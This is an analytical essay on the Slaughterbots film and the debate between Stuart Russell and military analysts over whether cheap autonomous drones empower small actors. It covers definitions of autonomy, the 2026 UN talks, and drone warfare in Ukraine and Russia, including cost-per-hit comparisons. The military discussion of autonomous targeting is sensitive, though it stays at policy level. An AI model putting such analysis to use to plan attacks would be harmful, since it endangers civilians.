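# Do cheap autonomous weapons empower small actors? The Slaughterbots film and its military critics

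## The film and the argument behind it

*Slaughterbots* is a 2017 arms-control film in which tiny drones hunt down and kill people without anyone steering them. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Russell wanted to persuade diplomats that small autonomous drones would become weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could obtain. Many military analysts thought he was wrong. Combatants in Ukraine, the Middle East, Africa and Myanmar have since used cheap drones on a large scale, which gives both sides of the debate evidence they lacked in 2017.

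The film runs for just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of a fictional arms company walks on to a stage, as if launching a phone, and shows the audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them. The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* quotes his pitch, "Just characterize him, release the swarm, and rest easy." The company claims that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city. The other storyline follows untraceable attacks on members of the US Congress and then on university students in several countries. At the end Russell appears in person and tells viewers that the film only combines and shrinks technologies that already exist. He says that artificial intelligence could do enormous good, even in defence, but that letting machines choose to kill people would devastate security and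 freedom, and that there is still time to prevent it.

Russell told Crowder (2017), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, how the film came about. A very senior US Defense Department official had assured him that the department's experts said autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that, and he concluded that if this official had misunderstood, everyone else probably had too. He wrote a one-page treatment, but little of it survived. The production company came up with the sales pitch, and the Institute paid for the film. The film uses no real drones, and even the one in the executive's hand is computer-generated.

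The film premiered that November in Geneva, at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Russell (2022) recalls that many of his AI colleagues thought the executive's presentation was real. The Russian ambassador, however, angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell usually answers by citing the Kargu, a Turkish drone whose maker advertised it as capable of autonomous hits on human targets. He acknowledged to the House of Lords that Turkey's ambassador now denies it was ever autonomous (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger turned think-tank analyst, also called the film science fiction in an op-ed excerpted by CNAS (2017).

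The Institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in late 2021. In the original, somebody unknown gets hold of a military product. In the sequel, the drones have become the preferred tool of "any group" that wants to do violence to a population, as Will Jones (2021) told the Institute's subscribers in *Special Newsletter*. Jones also answered the complaint that the first film was unrealistic by pointing out that such weapons had since reached the battlefield. The evidence for that was thin at the time. The best-known case was Libya in 2020, where Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters, according to Russell's reading of a UN report. In 2024, Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* still described such accounts as rumours. The sequel also calls for a new treaty along the lines that the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends,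 including a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Russell follows the UN definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The weapon needs neither consciousness nor malice to do this. Russell compares it to a chess program. People write and start the program, but nobody tells it which piece to take, and within a few moves it reaches positions that no one has seen before. Similarly, an autonomous weapon's choice of target depends on what its camera picks up after launch, which the person who launched it could not have known.

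Some governments have made the definition of an autonomous weapon less clear. Germany has listed self-awareness as a necessary attribute, and Britain has required that the weapon understand "higher-level intent". Russell complained to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the British standard is so high that Britain can renounce autonomous weapons while giving up only weapons that may never exist.

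A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, however small or cheap it is, because a person watches through its camera, picks the target and flies it there. With terminal guidance, software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, usually to a target that a person has chosen. This helps when jamming (radio interference) cuts the drone off from its pilot. The difference between terminal guidance and autonomy depends on who chose the target, and it can be small. In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account in which people programmed the drone to fly to the area and its software picked the object to hit. If the Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage are right, the drone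 was an autonomous weapon, even though a human chose the area.

A drone swarm is many drones that share information and coordinate their actions. A hundred drones launched together but flying independently are not a swarm, and a single drone can be autonomous. The film's drones are both autonomous and a swarm, but Russell's argument depends only on their autonomy, because a thousand autonomous drones would need no pilots even if they didn't coordinate. In practice, large numbers probably require some coordination. Zachary Kallenborn, a security analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that the drones must at least avoid colliding, and that human control of a truly massive swarm may be impossible anyway.

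### Russell's argument

Russell calls the property he fears scalability. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) argues that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and that so many soldiers need enough support to amount to a state. A million autonomous weapons, he argues, need just a few people to acquire and program them. The Institute's definition, in Taylor Jones (2021), *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, is that the harm depends solely on the number of weapons, not on how many people are available to operate them.

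The argument starts from the fact that software can be copied for free. A program that can find and attack a person takes skilled work to write, but only once. Russell often says that Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the job. The weapon's program also doesn't need the near-perfect reliability of a self-driving car, since a weapon that works half the time is still useful and the attacker can launch more.

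The argument is weakest on the price of hardware. In Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, a 2023 interview, Russell guessed that within a few years such a weapon might cost about as much as a landmine, or $6. A million of them would then cost $6 million, less than the roughly $9 million he had quoted to Breaking Defense in 2019 for one new American tank. But a landmine doesn't have to fly or see, and Scientific American put the AI-guided attack drones then available to armies at about $50,000 each. Those drones are larger and have a longer range, so the comparison is unfair to Russell, though perhaps no more unfair than the landmine comparison is to his critics. At $50,000 each, the film's $25 million would buy 500 drones, too few to kill half a city.

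Even very cheap drones would not by themselves support Russell's conclusion, because drones flown by hand need about one pilot each. An attacker who wants 1,000 drones in the air together needs about 1,000 pilots. Fifty pilots could fly them all in twenty rounds, but the defenders would have time to react between rounds. If the price halves, the same money buys 2,000 drones, but the attacker then has to recruit and train 2,000 pilots and, if the plan is secret, keep them quiet. The number of people becomes the limit. Autonomous drones remove that limit because they need only a launch crew, which grows somewhat with the number of drones but far less than one for one.

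By the same reasoning, autonomy adds little to a small attack, as Russell acknowledges. He told Crowder that anyone making only a few dozen drones may as well have people pilot them, because human pilots were still more effective. Attackers would run out of pilots only if they used tens of thousands of drones.

At that scale, he thinks the weapons would in some respects be worse than nuclear ones. Attackers could select their victims by age, sex or ethnicity and keep the city intact for their own use. The number of deaths could also rise from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing a line that everyone recognised as calamitous.

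### Why mass production matters

Russell has never considered a working prototype the hard part. In 2017 he estimated that a good team of doctoral students and postdocs could get the software working, and that a wartime crash programme would produce the finished weapon in large numbers in less than two years. In 2019 he told Breaking Defense that a prototype was already possible and that the barrier was mass production. Spy agencies cannot find everyone who makes a handful of armed drones, but a factory producing millions is much harder to hide, and he doubts that Islamic State could have set one up.

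In the strongest version of the argument, a major power mass-produces the weapons for its own reasons, and they then leak into the arms market, as rifles did. Small actors can get them without building them. Russell puts the number of AK-47s in non-government hands at around 100 million. He told Harter and Whittell that autonomous weapons would be "easily proliferated once major powers initiate mass production".

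This is why he takes his case to the major powers, and why he puts it to them as self-interest. Planners tend to imagine a new weapon only in the hands of their own side and its allies, an assumption he calls the sole ownership fallacy. His precedent is biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of extermination. Richard Nixon came to agree that they would leave the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell thinks the same reasoning should lead both countries to a ban on small anti-personnel autonomous weapons. (He regards autonomous submarines as a separate problem, since nobody will buy millions of them and few civilians live underwater.)

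The major powers have mostly not agreed with Russell. After his first presentation in Geneva, in 2015, he was extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. Experts were still debating the matter at a UN conference in Geneva in late 2026, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

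### What he has said since the invasion of Ukraine

The campaign did not soften after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A month into the war, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Institute, described swarms of slaughterbots to Fortune (2022) as a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction". When Zeta Alpha asked Russell a year into the war whether it had influenced his thinking, he talked mostly about diplomacy, saying that Russia kept trying to shut down the Geneva talks and that the United States and China trusted each other too little even to discuss verification. He also pointed out that chips from Western factories were still ending up in tanks during the war, so he did not expect any method to contain software. He thought a treaty would instead have to target the bulk manufacture and sale of the drones.

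He gave fuller evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023. He thought the human-piloted drones in Ukraine were probably raising casualties and making trenches less effective as protection. He conceded that most people in AI were surprised at how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived, which he said was partly because governments worried about breaking the laws of war and partly because the most talented researchers refused to work on such weapons. His main claim, unchanged since 2016, was that one person or a small group could launch as many of these weapons as they could afford, and that power would shift towards rogue states and non-state actors.

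By April 2024 he was telling Scientific American it was "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had moved to fully autonomous weapons, because jamming was so effective. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, made in 2017 and again to the Lords, that people launching small numbers of drones would gain nothing from autonomy. Where drones are being jammed, autonomy helps someone launching one drone as much as someone launching ten thousand.

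It is hard to establish how far Ukraine has gone towards fully autonomous weapons. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Its source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. In WTOP's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (April 2026), a Ukrainian official insisted that the aim was efficiency and not "100% autonomy".

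Russell is still working for a ban. In November 2026 he gave a similar warning about freely downloadable AI models. He said in an interview that within a year they could pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people (summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026).

### Which small actors, and what "empower" means

Russell and the Institute tend to list rogue states, terrorists, warlords and criminal gangs together as beneficiaries, but small actors differ greatly. A weaker state, such as Ukraine facing Russia, has a treasury, factories and an army that can train pilots by the thousand. An armed group has fighters and perhaps some territory or a foreign sponsor, but seldom an industry. A terrorist cell or a lone individual has few or no helpers and needs to stay hidden.

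A weaker state that wants to fly 1,000 drones can find 1,000 pilots if it has to, so autonomy saves it labour and perhaps gets its drones through jamming. Many armed groups would struggle to find that many pilots, and a terrorist cell could not, so the cell has the most to gain from autonomy. But the cell is also the least able to buy and store 1,000 drones without attracting attention, which is why Russell's case about terrorists depends so heavily on mass production and a poorly controlled arms market.

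"Empower" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an actor becomes able to do more harm than before, as when Taylor Jones writes that scalability "empowers" an individual inclined to wreak havoc. It can also mean that an actor gains power relative to a stronger opponent, as when Russell wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "tip the balance of power away from legitimate states".

An actor can easily become able to do more harm while growing weaker relative to its opponent. Suppose that a rebel group goes from 10 drones to 100 while the government it is fighting goes from 100 to 10,000. The rebels can now do perhaps ten times as much damage, but they have gone from having a tenth as many drones as the government to a hundredth as many. Russell made a similar point to the Lords when he said that the military advantages cancel out once both sides have the weapons. The weaker side may even end up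 worse off, since a weapon that scales with money favours the richer side. This may not matter to a terrorist cell, which can kill and frighten people without catching up with the state, but a weaker state trying to hold its border has to gain on its opponent.

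## Where military analysts disagree with the film, and with one another

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, criticized the film in an op-ed in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. Russell replied in January 2018 with his colleagues Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, and Scharre answered them in February. They hardly argued about engineering, because Scharre accepted that the technology for such drones already existed. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), which reprints the opening of his second article, he explained that people who agree about what is feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because so much depends on "how human institutions react to technology".

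Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre thought the film rested on: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence against them works, governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He rated these from questionable to "completely fanciful". A terrorist massacre on the film's scale needs all four to be true. They aren't independent, so giving each an even chance doesn't imply odds of one in sixteen for all four. If a government mass-produces the drones, terrorists are much likelier to get some, and Russell's argument depends on that link.

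### The four assumptions

Russell and his co-authors didn't think a government's intentions in mass-producing autonomous weapons mattered much. They called the weapons "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction". Even if an army ordered a million drones to use against enemy infantry, whoever held them could still turn them on a city.

The war in Ukraine shows that governments will buy small lethal drones in huge numbers, but they buy them to fight other armies, and people fly most of them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast, that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, mostly under remote control and not cooperating with each other. He expects more drones with slightly more autonomy each year over the next five to ten years, and probably some isolated uses of autonomous weapons. He expects small swarms in 15 to 20 years and, in 30 or 40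 years, combat too fast for people to manage. If the reports of the Ukrainian test and the Zaporizhzhia strike are right, the isolated uses have already happened, so his timetable may be too slow.

He also gives a reason to think armies will hand over more decisions to machines than they want to. If one side's machines make worse decisions but make them faster, the other side may have to let machines decide too. That supports Russell's case, though armies could carry out a few autonomous strikes without stockpiling millions of drones. Russell and his critics still disagree about whether any government will want that many anti-personnel drones.

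Scharre's harshest criticism was of the idea that people would be helpless. He called it a "farce" because the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. However, chicken wire can protect a window but not a crowd in the street, and jamming is much less effective against a drone that needs no pilot.

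Russell could also be right even if defences work to some extent. Felix Choussat (2026), who has restated the film's thesis, writes that 75% of some types of drones never reach their targets, yet drones have been decisive in Ukraine. If defences stop three quarters of an attack, 250 drones out of 1,000 get through, and so do 1,000 out of 4,000. A defence that stops a fixed share therefore only raises the attacker's costs. For Scharre to be right, defences must cope with growing numbers of drones at a price the defender can afford. According to Trench Art, a newsletter that covers the war in Ukraine, every measure there has countermeasures and the defences evolve along with the drones. Neither the film salesman's claim that his product is unstoppable nor Scharre's claim that helplessness is a farce is therefore likely to stay right for long.

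Scharre thought that governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, including drones like the film's, which have to come from an arms factory. But he thought that nobody could keep the underlying technology away from them, any more than anyone can stop them from driving cars into crowds, so they could still turn hobby drones into crude weapons.

Russell replies that Kalashnikovs also came from arms factories, and governments failed to contain them. Brookings (2021) similarly argues that AI in general is spreading quickly to less advanced states and non-state actors, whereas nuclear weapons need money, materials and expertise that only a wealthy and capable state can muster. This argument is more convincing for software than for a million physical drones. How far the drones spread would depend largely on how armies stored them. Armies hand out rifles to huge numbers of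 soldiers, some of whom lose them, sell them or desert with them, but they keep missiles under guard. A drone would probably spread like a rifle if it were as cheap as a landmine, but probably not if it cost $50,000.

The two sides disagree less about large coordinated attacks than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre (2018) wrote in his second article that non-state actors had just sent 13 drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker. He predicted more such attacks, which would be larger, more autonomous and eventually carried out by swarms, but he didn't think non-state actors were likely to get enough drones to count as a weapon of mass destruction. Russell doesn't expect a terrorist cell to build that many either, but the two disagree about whether a cell could one day buy thousands.

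Other analysts are split on this point. In 2019 an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, called swarming attacks by terrorists "of particular concern" and cited the film as an illustration. An analyst at the Hoover Institution was somewhat reassured that non-state actors have rarely been the first to use advanced technology, but expected them to use whatever became widely available to civilians. Such technology would give them better drones, but not necessarily thousands of them.

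### The dispute over a ban

Russell wants a treaty mainly because it would stop companies from mass-producing these weapons openly. Scharre objected that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons. He also doubted that a ban would cover the weapons in the film, since they pick out their victims quite precisely. Russell and his co-authors replied that history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would fail, and that it was "at best, wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

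Scharre and Russell were partly arguing about different things. Scharre is right that a treaty can't remove hobby drones from the shops, but Russell never said that it could. Russell's treaty is meant to stop factories from mass-producing autonomous weapons. It could easily prevent the sale of millions of them even if it failed to stop a terrorist with a few home-made drones.

Verification is a bigger problem for Russell. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, in a discussion of nuclear command systems, that inspectors can count missile silos but can't easily check a promise that depends on software. The same applies to drones. Russell's plan to control factories rather than check software looked more practical in 2017, when few factories made small lethal drones of any kind. Armies now buy piloted drones in bulk, so a treaty that allowed those but banned autonomous ones would have to distinguish between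 products that may differ only in their code.

The precedent of biological weapons is also weaker than Russell suggests. Scharre thinks the United States would do without them even if other countries cheated, because the risk of infecting its own people is too high. Drones that leak onto the arms market can also hurt the country that made them, but that takes years, and a government can persuade itself that it won't happen.

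Landmines may be a better precedent. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre explained that armies could use mines lawfully if they marked and recorded their minefields. Many instead scattered mines from the air, and campaigners responded by seeking a complete ban. Armies might likewise use autonomous weapons carefully in a few situations and then everywhere. Scharre called this a "reasonable and defensible argument" for a ban, but he also gave the usual reply that the laws of war already forbid the slaughter of civilians, so a treaty that forbids it again adds nothing.

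Opponents of a ban want different things. Tom Simpson, a former Royal Marine who now teaches philosophy and public policy at Oxford, agrees in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* that the world would be better if these weapons never existed. But he wants regulation and serious arms control instead of a ban. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* argues that autonomous systems would often do better than people in defensive roles, and that governments should concentrate on developing them lawfully.

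Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because armies have such strong reasons to want the weapons, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. He told the Harvard International Review that the important question was whether the United States, Russia and China could agree on any constraints or rules. The Future of Life Institute doesn't seek a total ban either. According to *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, it has concentrated on weapons that kill people and treats autonomous weapons that fight other military hardware as a more complicated case.

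### The UN talks

States had a chance to settle some of this in Geneva in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Before the conference, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) said its task was to discuss what could become the basis of a future instrument on autonomous weapons.

The conference failed to start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, which threw the week into disarray, and then refused to accept "negotiate" in the final report. On the morning of Saturday 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the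 weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

A group of experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Even if they recommend that it should, the convention works by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement". Russell wrote in 2022 that arguments based on merit play at best a secondary role in arms-control diplomacy, and this conference is good evidence for that. A ban from this forum will probably arrive after armies have spent several more years building the weapons it is meant to prevent.

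### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn (2020), another military analyst, disagrees with Scharre. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, he argues that some drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. He applies the label only to armed, fully autonomous swarms, in which the drones both move and choose targets by themselves.

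Calling a drone swarm a weapon of mass destruction has practical consequences. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid countries from placing weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor or on celestial bodies. Neither treaty defines the term, so both would apply to any swarm that qualified. The label may also affect decisions about going to war. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17% of respondents wanted the US military involved in Syria, and 63% would want it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

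An earlier review had found 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" in use by the US government alone, so Kallenborn asked why people put nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a class of their own. He found three reasons: how much harm they do, how immoral they seem, and the unusual ways they kill, such as disease or radiation. Drones kill by conventional means, so his case has to rest on scale and morality.

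On scale, he argues that a swarm can grow large enough to exceed any death toll chosen as the threshold. That is true, but 10,000 bombers could also exceed any threshold. Unlike the bombers, the swarm doesn't need thousands of crew, so his argument is the same as Russell's argument about scalability, and it fails for any swarm in which people still choose the targets.

Kallenborn's evidence that swarms grow easily is also weak. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he pointed out that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later. But these were light shows, which nobody tries to stop, and if the drones follow a pre-programmed routine, they aren't a swarm by his own definition. He acknowledged that he knew of no true swarm used in combat and no non-state actor that had developed one. He considered drones less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and he expected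 swarms to be a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons because so many kinds of defence work against them.

The moral argument is that a fully autonomous swarm can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. It would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow, then work out whether the person with the rifle was a soldier or a farmer, and whether a soldier was too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn wrote in 2020 that this might require near-human AI, which he thought unlikely in the near future. Scharre now thinks AI could probably become better than people at recognising the rifle. He still considers it extremely hard to judge whether the person holding it is a combatant, because in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits.

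This argument may therefore stop applying as the technology improves. Kallenborn discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that robots could eventually distinguish civilians better than soldiers do, partly because they have no emotions to cloud their judgment and can risk holding their fire. Kallenborn doubts some of Arkin's reasons but accepts that future technology could reduce the problem. He also accepts that the danger depends on where the weapon is. An autonomous gun turret on the Antarctic ice threatens almost nobody, he writes, but one with wheels could roll into a research station.

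The moral argument also fits badly with the film, in which the drones recognise individual faces. Russell fears that the weapons will be too selective, whereas Kallenborn fears they won't be selective enough. Both could be right, because software that can match a face can't necessarily identify a lawful target. But Kallenborn's fear applies mainly to armies that want to obey the law, since a terrorist who wants to kill civilians doesn't care whether the drone can distinguish them from soldiers.

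Scale is the better of Kallenborn's two arguments, and it supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. A large enough autonomous swarm could cause mass death, but that doesn't put a swarm of five drones in the same class as a nuclear bomb. He comes close to saying so when he suggests that an attack by 10,000 drones on civilians might justify military intervention, but an attack by two drones on a military base during a war probably would not.

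### The opposite worry

Although Scharre dismisses the film's terrorist scenario, he takes seriously the possibility that autonomous weapons will help dictators. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that one of the last checks on a dictator is that security forces may refuse to fire on their own people. When communism collapsed in eastern Europe, some refused because the protesters were their friends and families. Chinese troops did fire at Tiananmen Square, so the check is unreliable, but autonomous weapons could remove it. The economics writer Noah Smith has given a similar warning about "robot lords", and *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, discusses how a small group might seize power.

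The reasoning is the same as Russell's, but applied to a ruler instead of a terrorist. A ruler who can clear a square with 50 technicians instead of 10,000 soldiers can choose them for loyalty, pay them well, and worry about what far fewer people think.

This worry also depends on fewer of the assumptions that Scharre attacked. The ruler's government can order drones legally, so it doesn't have to wait for them to leak on to the arms market. It doesn't have to hide them either, and the crowd has no air defences. Somebody who finds the film's terrorists implausible can still believe that autonomous weapons will make dictatorships harder to overthrow. Kallenborn adds that some governments, such as Iraq's, have sought civilian deaths as a strategic goal, since a terrified population is less of a threat to the regime.

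Autonomous weapons could strengthen both rulers and their enemies, because they reduce the number of willing people anyone needs in order to use force. That helps whoever has weapons but few willing people, such as a rich government with an army that may not be loyal, or a terrorist cell with five members. It hurts movements whose main strength is the number of their supporters, because a hundred thousand protesters can't win over drones as they can sometimes win over the soldiers in front of them.

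A government could therefore become safer from its own population and less safe from a handful of killers. Each change could encourage the other, because a government that fears drone attacks has a reason, or at least an excuse, to buy autonomous weapons for its police, and every police stockpile is another source of leaked drones. Large states could also gain an advantage over small ones because they can afford more drones.

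## Have cheap drones helped weaker states? Ukraine and Iran

Scholars were arguing about whether cheap drones favour weaker states well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, predicted that large numbers of small, smart weapons might overwhelm a few very capable ones, and that smaller countries and groups would gain a great deal of military power. He meant this as a warning to the United States, which mostly buys small numbers of very capable weapons.

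Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on new weapons at the Pentagon, calls the trend "precise mass". Armies used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones, but now they can afford accurate weapons in large numbers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he cited Ukraine, the Red Sea and the fighting between Israel and Iran as proof that the character of war had changed. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) wrote in *Stealth and Scale* that precise weapons had become "much more widely available to weak powers".

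Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, which studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They argue that air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding aircraft and finding them, and that drones need expensive supporting equipment and highly trained people to survive it, which stronger states have more of. An earlier brief by Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) found that drones "have not reduced the gap between stronger and weaker actors".

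However, Calcara and his co-authors looked only at drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, such as the Turkish Bayraktar. They were right about those. Hammes himself acknowledged in the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024) that the Bayraktar shocked the Russians early in the war but that Russian air defences then neutralised it. FPV drones and long-range attack drones aren't meant to come back, so an army may still get good value from FPV drones if it loses four out of five, which isn't true of Bayraktars.

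Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues more broadly that armies adapt. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones helping to find its targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First, so he saw steady improvement rather than a revolution. Soldiers had spread out, taken cover and hidden, which greatly reduces what a new weapon can do in practice.

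Horowitz is mainly describing what weak states can now do, while Calcara is describing how far behind they remain, so both could be right.

### Ukraine's record

Biddle's figures are now out of date. When he wrote, some people believed that artillery caused 80–90% of Ukrainian casualties, but drones have since replaced it as the main cause. Kirichenko, writing for the US Army War College in October 2025, put drones' share of battlefield casualties at roughly 70–80%. The Carnegie Endowment estimated 70% in January 2026.

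Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, wrote in April in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units made up 20% of Ukraine's force and caused over 80% of enemy casualties. If so, a soldier in a drone unit causes about 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. This comparison slightly understates the infantry's contribution, because they hold the line that Russian troops have to come into the open to attack.

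Drones have also let Ukraine do damage that it could hardly have done with conventional ships and aircraft. Ukraine estimated in 2024 that a campaign relying heavily on uncrewed boats had damaged or destroyed a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. In June 2025 it attacked several Russian airfields with small drones in a covert operation, Spiderweb. Kirichenko reports that the attack damaged 34% of Russia's long-range bombers and cost Russia $7 billion. Those are Ukraine's own figures and may be too high, but even a tenth of that damage would have been an excellent return on one or two truckloads of small drones. The attack would be hard to repeat because it depended on surprise.

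On land, drones have mostly stopped people from moving. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, by an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS who visited Ukraine in October 2025, describes vehicle movement within 15 kilometres of the eastern front as difficult to impossible. This is roughly what one would expect from Biddle's argument. Armies have adapted by dispersing and hiding, which leaves them unable to manoeuvre.

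A sceptical article in War on the Rocks argues that Ukraine's drones mainly substitute for weapons it lacks and have produced stalemate. Both points seem right, but both are consistent with drones having helped Ukraine. A weaker state that is being invaded needs substitutes for the weapons it lacks and would gladly accept a stalemate. Ukraine may even be doing slightly better than stalemate. Wells and Kryzhanivska (2026) report Ukraine's claim to have made a net gain of land in March 2026, its first in three years.

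So far, drones have helped whichever side is defending. They would help Ukraine less if it were trying to retake a fifth of the country quickly, because Russian drones stop Ukrainian vehicles too.

### Russia's response

Russia has copied what works for Ukraine. In February 2024, CNAS concluded that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because much of the technology is commercial and new ideas soon spread to the other side.

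The best example is the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, civilian engineers and volunteers developed it in garages, and the Russian government then paid for mass production. It was first reported in combat in May 2024. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of one version, compared with about 400 Lancets, an older drone with similar capabilities that costs around ten times as much. Russia therefore gets some of the benefit of Ukraine's decentralised innovation, and has a bigger state to pay for the results.

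Russia has done the same with Iran's Shahed. Zagorodnyuk writes that Russia has recently launched almost 1,000 long-range attack drones a night. The Irregular Warfare Center cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying that Russia planned to have 165,000 people in its drone force by the end of 2026.

Keeping up with this is expensive. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and reportedly 4 million in 2025, and its 2026 budget allows about €30 billion for 9 million. That averages more than €3,000 per drone, so "cheap" is relative. Ukraine relies on foreign aid to pay for them, and few other weak states could count on as much aid.

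Ukraine also depends on foreign satellite links, which is risky because access can be restricted. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, an American company's satellite service, on Russian long-range drones. A weak state that steers its drones through foreign satellites has to stay on good terms with their owner.

Ukraine is probably better off than it would be in a war without drones, even though Russia has copied it and now has enormous numbers of them too. Without drones, Ukraine would be fighting mainly with artillery, aircraft and infantry, and Russia has a large lead in those that is hard to close. Much of the war is now fought with drones instead, and Ukraine can compete in those.

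### The cost of a hit

Most piloted FPV drones fail, so cost per hit is a more useful figure than price. It is the price divided by the success rate. For example, a $500 drone that succeeds 20% of the time costs $2,500 per hit.

Terminal guidance raises both the price and the success rate. Suppose that it adds $500 to the price and that 80% of the drones then succeed:

| Drone | Success rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
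|---|---|---|---|
| $500, piloted throughout | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
| $500, piloted throughout | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| $1,000, with terminal guidance | 80% | 1.25 | $1,250 |

Guidance that doubles a drone's price saves money only if it more than doubles the success rate. If guided drones succeed 80% of the time, guidance halves the cost per hit when piloted drones succeed 20% of the time, but saves nothing when they succeed 40% of the time.

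Sources disagree about how often piloted drones succeed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Kirichenko reports that AI raises accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%. CSIS also writes that one or two drones can now often do the work of eight or nine, which implies a success rate of only 11–13% for the older drones. Much of CSIS's evidence came from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the drones. The definition of success may also be loose, since Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point.

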